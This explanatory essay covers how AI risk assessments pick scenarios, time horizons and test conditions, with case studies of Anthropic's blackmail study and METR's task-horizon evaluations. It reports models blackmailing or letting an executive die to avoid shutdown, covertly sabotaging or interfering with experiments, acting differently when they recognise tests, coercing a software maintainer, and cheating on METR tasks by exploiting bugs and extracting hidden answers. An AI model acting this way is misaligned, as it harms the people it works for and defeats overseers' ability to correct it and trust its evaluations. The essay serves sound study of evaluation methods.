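# Scenarios, Time Horizons and Test Conditions in AI Risk Assessments: How They Are Chosen, Disclosed and Audited

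## The choices behind a risk assessment

A frontier AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm the most capable general-purpose AI models could do and how likely that harm is. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their own models, and government institutes and independent testing organisations assess them too. The results may appear in a system card, which describes one model, or in a risk report, a published argument about the overall level of risk from a developer's models and practices. The harms considered are mostly large, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, help with a biological weapon, or an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

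Much of the method for assessing AI risk comes from older industries. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and follows the international standard ISO 31000 in dividing risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Assessors find the risks and their sources, work out how each could come about and how likely it is, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier planning stage, in which an organisation sets the scope of the assessment and the criteria for judging the risks. These choices determine much of the outcome, though readers tend to turn straight to the results.

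Testing alone cannot produce a risk figure. A test may show that a model can find flaws in software, but whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model, which targets they choose and what defences those targets have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves. Assessors use assumptions to get from a test score to an estimate of harm, and they have wide freedom in choosing those assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out, for instance, that the European Union's code of practice for AI models asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

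### Scenarios, baselines and test conditions

A scenario is a course of events that could lead to harm, specified by who or what acts, the means used, the defences faced and the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has nine scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a vector, which is the attacker's way in. They range from attackers who trick the staff of data-rich businesses with deceptive messages to a far more capable group that spies on targets of interest to states, using malware that keeps changing its form. Assessors call a family of related scenarios a threat model, and a specific route to harm within it a pathway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws pathways as causal maps, partly to find where a safeguard could interrupt them.

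Risk assessors cannot model every possible course of events, so they have to choose which scenarios to include. According to Jackson and colleagues, the field has no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, and coverage remains incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have catalogued attackers' methods for years.

The next choice is the baseline, the world against which assessors measure added risk. Criminals broke into computer networks long before language models existed, so attributing every future break-in to AI would make little sense. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from the historical frequency of similar events, and then estimates how much risk the models add, called the marginal risk. This approach works less well when the AI system itself is the actor, because a world without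 such systems has no loss-of-control incidents to count.

Developers do not agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that they compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. The last two comparisons can hide a gradual rise in risk. If, hypothetically, every new model were 10% riskier than the one before, each assessment would report a small increase, but the risk would more than double after eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same concern about a slippery slope. It also objects to using every available model as a baseline when some badly safeguarded ones are already widely available, since a developer could make its own model look safer by comparing it with those.

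Test conditions are the settings of an evaluation: the tools a model gets, whether its safeguards are on, how many attempts and how much computing power it has, what defences it faces, and how the testers score it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will have. For example, a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will look nearly harmless in a single try, but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and a low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks an ability. Participants in the workshop also raised evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it may change how the model behaves.

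### Coverage date, validity period and harm horizon

Time enters an assessment in three places, and published verdicts often run them together.

The coverage date is the last day whose models, events and evidence the assessors took into account. It matters because risk depends on what the observer knows. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Asked whether it was risky to reach in, he would have said no. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational observers with the same evidence should reach the same figure. Readers can hold assessors to that standard only if the assessors state what evidence they had.

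The validity period is how long after the coverage date, or for which later AI models, the conclusion is supposed to hold. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed state of the defences. Because attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month, Jackson and colleagues doubt that a single representative attack covers even a year. Assessors can shorten the validity period, update often, or build the changes into the risk model, which adds many more uncertain numbers.

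The harm horizon is how far into the future the assessors count harmful consequences. Suppose a model helps someone begin work on a weapon in March, and the weapon kills people two years later. An assessment with a one-year harm horizon leaves out those deaths, even if the assessors' judgement of the model remained correct all year. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers often assess a model early in its life, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into products and large numbers of people use them.

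METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, publishes a "time horizon" for AI systems that differs from all of these. It is better called a task horizon, because it measures capability by the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A model with a task horizon of eight hours at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need far less time. The figure does not measure how long a safety verdict holds.

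### Adding up the risk

Kaplan and Garrick reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario gives one set of answers, a triplet, and the list of triplets is the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) carries the definition over to AI. For a single total, assessors multiply and add:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ + r

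Here p is the probability of a scenario within the harm horizon, h is the harm it would do, and r is a remainder for scenarios that nobody listed. If an event can happen more than once, p becomes the expected number of occurrences. Anthropic divides the sum differently in its 2026 risk reports. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a version from insurance in which the total loss up to time t is the sum of the losses from all events up to t, so the formula requires a time period.

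*CENTRY* (2026) likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. Kaplan and Garrick themselves disliked using a single number, because multiplying probability by damage can make a rare catastrophe equal to a frequent nuisance. They thought decision-makers should see a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage, with a range around it for the analysts' own uncertainty. I think they were right that a single number loses this information, though thresholds and laws usually need some number to refer to.

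A risk tolerance, the level of risk that society or a company agrees not to exceed, also needs a unit of time, because any constant chance above zero climbs towards certainty over a long enough period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over five years, that tolerance permits a cumulative chance of 41%. American aviation rules allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 plane-years. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The aviation and nuclear units also account for the number of hours flown or plants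 in operation, whereas "per year" in an AI tolerance doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each model, to each developer or to all of them together. Ten developers could each stay within a limit while their combined risk exceeds it.

As an invented example, suppose a certain AI-enabled attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in the first month. If the chance stays the same every month, the risk of at least one attack within n months is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1.2% after one year and 2.4% after two. Now suppose the monthly chance doubles every four months, because models improve or because more people learn to misuse them. It reaches about 5.4% in the last month of the second year, and the cumulative risk is about 3.6% after one year and 29% after two. A tester could not tell the two cases apart by measuring anything in the first month. They differ only in the assumed growth, which has little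 effect on the cumulative risk until the harm horizon gets long.

| Invented example: chance of at least one attack | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, constant monthly chance of 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| One scenario, monthly chance doubles every four months | 3.6% | 29% |
| Two independent scenarios, each constant at 0.1% a month | 2.4% | 4.7% |

If the tolerance is 2% per year, the risk in the first row is acceptable. It is also acceptable over two years, since 2.4% in two years is about 1.2% per year. But if the assessors left out a second scenario, independent of the first and equally likely, including it would raise the first-year risk to 2.4%. The risk would then be unacceptable, even though no estimate was wrong.

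Omitting a rarer scenario can distort the verdict more, even if it barely changes the probability. Suppose the first attack would cost $1 billion, while the missing one has a monthly chance of only 0.01% but would cost $100 billion. Including the missing attack raises the chance of any attack in a year from 1.2% to 1.3%, still within the tolerance. The expected loss rises from about $12 million to about $132 million, which an assessor who checks only the probability would miss.

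### Scenarios nobody has imagined

Engineers have worked on making such lists complete for half a century, mostly through probabilistic risk assessment. The method came out of the Apollo programme and nuclear power, where the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was its first large application. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and traces back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If the components' failure rates are known, the analyst can calculate a failure rate for the whole system.

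A language model has no such parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) keeps the structure of the method but gives up most of its precision. Assessors go through a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how these could lead to harm in society, and also work backward from harms to their possible sources in the system. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each placement. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that without this record, nobody can verify what a safety claim covers.

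The estimated probability of a scenario depends on whether its steps are treated as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying ability determines the outcome of all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

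Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who would never trust such an analysis because he feared the scenarios that the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from evidence, as with any other category. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no such event has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list.

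A record with no events is stronger evidence of safety the longer it is. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough measure of this. If every value for the yearly chance of an event is treated as equally plausible at the start, and n years then pass without one, the rule puts the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2). A thousand reactor-years without an event bring it down to 0.1%, while three such years with a new technology leave it at 20%. That 20% mostly reflects the starting assumption, so nobody should publish it as an estimate of AI risk, but it shows how little three years can rule out. The rule also assumes that the underlying chance stays the same from year to year, which is hard to believe for models that change every few months.

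Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those nobody has imagined. They want standing teams to keep shrinking the last group by writing detailed catastrophe stories. Insurance underwriters would then separately estimate the probability and losses for each story. This separation is meant to keep writers from judging the likelihood of their own stories. Under the paper's assumptions about costs, the process gives better estimates than the observed record alone, but it cannot show how much remains unimagined.

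### Stress tests, forecasts and worst-case bounds

The same scenario can serve different purposes. In a stress test, assessors suppose that a severe but plausible event has happened and ask whether the system would cope. Bank supervisors do this with imaginary recessions. Carpenter and colleagues quote a case in which the American government asked terrorism insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta, in a light wind from the southwest. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was, so good results in such an exercise show only that they could pay the claims.

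A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen. It needs probabilities, a time period and, ideally, a record of past forecasts to check it against. The 1.2% in the invented example would be a forecast if someone really believed in the constant monthly chance.

Assessors use a worst-case bound to answer a third question, which is how high the risk could be given what they are willing to assume. The 3.6% in the example is a bound on the first year's risk only if the monthly chance starts no higher than 0.1% and doubles no faster than every four months, and if unlisted scenarios add no risk. Assessors need to justify each of these conditions separately.

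Confusing the last two is probably the more serious mistake in practice. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suspected that many current methods produce something close to a lower bound, because a sum over some of the scenarios tends to be smaller than the sum over all of them. Such a figure can still be useful for comparing safeguards. But a regulator who wants to know that risk stays under a threshold needs an upper bound, which a partial list of scenarios cannot provide, however careful the work on each one.

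### Grounds for a choice

Past incidents are the most natural reason to include a scenario. They show that it can happen and give a starting frequency. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. It is also hard to say afterwards how much an AI system contributed to an attack. A deeper weakness is what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. An assessor who uses only past incidents will leave out harms that new capabilities make possible for the first time.

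Expert judgement can cover risks that are not in the record, but it is expensive, and few experts know both AI and a field such as virology. Their agreement may also be shallow, since a reviewer given a long list of someone else's estimates can easily approve them without much scrutiny. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested for this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities, with their explanations, sent to a cybersecurity reviewer. An outside auditor could repeat this check at little cost. Some researchers now use language models as simulated experts. This is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues consider it somewhat circular because the estimates come from the kind of system being assessed.

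Systematic enumeration, as in the taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues, protects against picking only familiar or convenient scenarios, but readers may trust a full table just because it looks complete. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett caution that taxonomies without empirical data can mislead in this way. Assessors can reduce this problem by justifying what they leave out. Campos and colleagues would let a developer drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to document the reason. Outsiders can then dispute a particular omission instead of guessing at it.

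The remaining ground is precaution, where assessors include a scenario, or assume the worse growth rate, because they cannot rule it out and the harm would be very large. This is often sensible for setting a threshold. But almost nothing can be ruled out, so precaution alone gives no reason to stop at one scenario rather than go on to a more frightening one. Assessors who rely on it also tend to examine only one of the options. Kaplan and Garrick raised this objection against the critics of nuclear power, arguing that whatever a society does instead of building reactors also carries risks, and that the list of those risks is just as incomplete.

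## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and the realism of test scenarios

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which language models working as email assistants at a fictional company blackmailed an executive to stop him from shutting them down. Some models did so in 96% of runs. The study shows unusually clearly how much a result can depend on the scenario, because the blackmail almost vanished when the researchers removed the scenario's main pressures.

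### The scenario and the results

The idea for the experiment came from a test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. As Nolan (2025) recounts in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, the researchers placed the model inside a fictional company and let it read internal emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. They also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its responses.

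The June study extended this test to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The model also had a goal, which *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) describes as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company's new leadership had other priorities, so the model faced a goal conflict as well as the threat of replacement.

The emails ruled out most peaceful ways of preventing the shutdown. Transcripts in Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*, show that the company's leaders had approved the plan and given the executive, Kyle, full authority. A colleague had already objected and failed to change his mind. The model could send emails but had no access to other technical systems. It could always accept the shutdown, but would then fail at its goal. According to Nolan, the researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice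 between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer more options.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model, so the 95% confidence interval for a measured rate of 96% is about 90% to 98%. That interval applies only to this exact scenario, and more runs of it would not show how often the models would resort to blackmail in a different one.

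The researchers then varied the two pressures. When the company neither threatened to replace the model nor acted against the model's goal, the blackmail rate fell to practically zero. Either pressure alone produced harmful behaviour in some models. The threat and the goal conflict therefore caused the behaviour, at least in this setting, and a report of the 96% without the control runs would leave out the evidence for that cause.

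In a more extreme version, the executive's life depended on an emergency alert that the model could cancel. Nolan reports that most models took actions leading to his death when they faced both pressures. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

### What a contrived scenario can prove

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, criticised this kind of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare work on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts looked successful for years, until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted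 the signs they hoped for.

Summerfield and colleagues think that elaborate test scenarios can do the same to language models. In the blackmail study, the researchers gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and blocked the alternatives. A model that resorts to blackmail may be following its instructions, or continuing a story that leads towards blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict under a harmless cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They also compare language models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to be violent offstage.

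Their complaint that many scheming studies lack control conditions does not apply to the blackmail study, which had them. The comparison with actors is also only partly reassuring, because a model with a working email account can send a real threat while playing a role. Their main objection still holds, because the control runs removed the pressure and did not test what the model does when the pressure remains but it has decent alternatives.

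Anthropic and its collaborators defend such scenarios as a way to search for possible failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invent situations in which an AI agent's failure would plausibly do harm, run them on several models, and keep adjusting them in search of failures. They call their findings early warning signs and advise caution about the frequencies. Like a bank stress test, this method can reveal a weakness, but the failure rate is unrepresentative because the scenarios are adjusted to find failures.

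Lynch and colleagues also point to one real case of coercion. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A single incident is very little evidence of how often AI agents coerce people, but it makes it harder to dismiss such coercion as something that only happens in fiction.

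The disagreement becomes easier to handle if the expected number of blackmail attempts in a year is written as

A = N × s × b

Here N is the number of tasks that AI agents carry out each year with access to private messages, s is the share of those tasks that resemble the scenario, and b is the chance of blackmail when they do. The study measured b for one version of the scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that N is 100 million and b is 96%. If one task in ten million resembles the scenario, there would be about ten blackmail attempts a year. If one in 100,000 does, there would be 960. The blackmail rate is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot use it to judge which is closer to reality.

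A developer can reasonably conclude from the study that its safety training had not removed this behaviour, and that agents with access to compromising information need restrictions or human supervision. The study does not show that blackmail is common. The criticism is a good reason not to publish the 96% figure as an estimate of real-world risk, but it does not show that the risk is small, and Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that it is. They say they want more rigorous methods because they take the danger seriously.

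### When a model recognises the test

Another problem with a contrived scenario is that the model may recognise it as a test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested.

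The comparison gives only limited support for the obvious interpretation, that models behave better when they suspect a test and that tests therefore understate the danger. The researchers did not randomly assign the model's belief about whether a run was real, and whatever led it to treat a particular run as real may also have made blackmail more likely. The model's stated belief may also differ from what drives its behaviour.

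Later results are mixed. In one of the 2026 scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional research project and objects to a planned experiment. Lynch and colleagues found that it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With so few runs, the difference between 58% and 50% could easily be chance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a gap in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Models that reason a lot about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a biased test can still be useful for comparing models.

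Researchers also disagree about what counts as evaluation awareness. One way to measure it is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. A 2025 paper found that frontier models do this better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues, who discuss the paper, object to calling this awareness, because recognising a test in someone else's transcript differs from recognising that one is being tested. They compare the model to a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones but does not know from that ability whether its own computer is indoors.

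Measurements of how well models spot tests also depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from transcripts of current safety tests and of ordinary use. The study found that the choice of model for writing the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, and that changing that model could reorder the ranking of the models under test. Prompt wording also mattered, since prompts that worked well on one model could leave another performing close to chance. A claim that one model is better than another at spotting tests therefore needs the same disclosure of test conditions as any other result.

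Testers also cannot rely on what a model says to tell whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for a representation of being tested in the internal activations of six open-weight models, checked whether the models mentioned a test in their output, and altered the activations to see whether behaviour changed. The three measures did not match. In one model family, the researchers found evaluation awareness even in the base model, before any training to act as an assistant, and the first stage of that training amplified it.

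A model may recognise a test without saying so, so counting the runs in which it mentions one may miss many in which it recognises one. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts without such remarks, but concede that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition. This uncertainty also affects overall judgements of risk, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

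More realistic tests may help for a while. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and lets a new model continue them, using another model to simulate the responses of any software tools. Inconsistencies in those simulated responses can still reveal that the conversation is a test. The company warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so evidence that a scenario was convincing in 2025 can't be assumed to apply to a model released in 2026.

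### When the test becomes famous

The Next Web (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero in the blackmail scenario, far better than earlier models. Safety training may have improved the models' behavior in general, or only in this well-known scenario.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work on this training at Anthropic, provide evidence on both possibilities. They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered its average misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to only 15%. Training it on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these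 lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller set of training examples, less similar to the test scenarios, worked equally well. In these conversations the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself has nothing to gain or lose. Three million tokens (the units of text that models process) of these conversations produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, which suggests that it learned something more general from the advice, although most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

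Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the look-alike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Its blackmail score had therefore become a poor guide to its general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misbehaviour harder for a developer to detect without reducing it much.

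Opus 4.5's score of zero is better evidence because that model never trained on the look-alikes, but it is still not fully independent of the test. Anthropic used the blackmail scenario and similar tests to decide which training methods worked, which favours methods that happen to do well on them. The scenario is also public. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* noted that Anthropic was releasing its methodology so that others could replicate the study. Publication also means that descriptions of the test can end up in the training data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out for their experimental models, whose initial training predated the study, but the same reasoning doesn't cover models with more recent training data.

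Kutasov and colleagues also partly support the critics' explanation of the blackmail. They think that Claude 4's safety training covered too few situations in which the model acts through software tools, so the model treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the problem, even though the stories were not about blackmail. If this explanation is right, the scenario's fictional feel contributed to the result, but a real situation that resembled such a story could still trigger the same behaviour.

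New scenarios provide a better check than repeating the old one. In the sabotage scenario of 2026, Lynch and colleagues found no covert sabotage by any Claude model. But Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both models told the team each time. Open interference is much less serious than blackmail, and the researchers had developed the scenario partly against Opus 4.5, which may have raised its rate. Even so, a model can evidently score zero on the blackmail test and still interfere with its operators' decisions. A behaviour that appears in none of 20 runs could also have a true rate of up to about 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

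### Beyond single prompts

Anthropic returned to the design of such tests on 13 November 2026 in *Building strong safety evaluations*, which starts from the fact that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests that somebody built. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a test of what the model can do. Summerfield and colleagues thought the blackmail scenario revealed little about this propensity.

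One recommendation concerns single-prompt tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that users often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that answers the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam step by step as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless alone. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

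The chance of at least one failure grows over a conversation, as it does over repeated attempts. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply to each message would give at least one bad reply in 18% of ten-message conversations. If the requests escalated gradually, the chance would probably rise with each message, making the single-prompt score even more misleading.

A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people who need support. Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together. It also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that show whether a particular change caused the behaviour. The blackmail study included both kinds. The original scenario produced the 96% blackmail rate, and the control runs showed what caused it.

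Longer conversations produce more text than people can easily read, so testers often use another model to grade them. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that such judges can overlook harmful content and favour models from their own developer. The warning also applies to the 2026 follow-up, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded every run, including its own. Lynch and colleagues state that their error bars do not account for the judge's mistakes. But they have published all 240 transcripts from the sabotage scenario, so outsiders can regrade those runs and check whether the rates hold.

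## METR's evaluations of OpenAI models: scoring rules and how far ahead a verdict reaches

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the task horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it had tested before release: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three come from the same test runs and differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. In its earlier reports on OpenAI models, METR also had to choose how far ahead to extend a verdict to models that OpenAI had not yet built.

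### How METR computes a task horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks in research and software engineering. It aims for self-contained tasks with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two hours and eight hours average to four. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years of relevant experience but, like new hires, don't know the particular project. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

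The AI model then attempts each task six times, inside a program called a scaffold that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% task horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% task horizon of H divided by 4^(1/k).

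For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes k about 0.82. The same curve implies a success rate of about 16% on tasks that take a human 20 hours and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

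A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Giving it more attempts would therefore help much less than if each attempt were independent.

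### Three figures for one model

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

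| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. No task in the suite is anywhere near that long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The larger figures come from extending the curve beyond the lengths of the tasks tested. If a model succeeded at 80% of 12-hour tasks and its curve had the same slope as Codex-Max's, its 50% horizon would be about 65 hours, even if nobody had tested it on a task longer than 16 hours. A few changed results on the longest tasks can therefore move the estimate by days. Discarding the cheating runs didn't avoid this problem, because it left METR with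 no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Each rule also assumes something about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have completed any of those runs honestly, which probably understates its ability. Discarding the runs assumes that cheating was unrelated to the chance of honest success, although a model has more reason to cheat when a task is hard. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can satisfy the scorer by any means, which may matter for some threats but isn't the same as being able to do the work. A better test would close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR also suspects that how often models cheat depends partly on test conditions such as the prompts and the wording of the instructions.

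The scoring rule had mattered much less for Codex-Max, seven months earlier, than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest. In 385 runs by Codex-Max on the longer task sets, a monitoring model flagged 27 as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 runs (4% of the total) as failures lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The change was large for so few runs, but it was well within the confidence interval and did not affect METR's conclusion.

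METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

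That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied the scores, and the trend doesn't establish that any particular model follows it. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

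METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and OpenAI had reported it. If a future model visibly misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. A lower rate of detected cheating would make the task horizon easier to calculate, but it would not necessarily mean the model was safer.

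### The success bar and the shortage of long tasks

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart based on it cannot show whether a model is reliable. He notes that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95%. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict which jobs AI will take over, but for risk, the right bar depends on the scenario. A tool that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can see at once whether an attempt has worked and loses nothing by trying again, while an AI system that has to stay hidden for months would need to succeed much more consistently.

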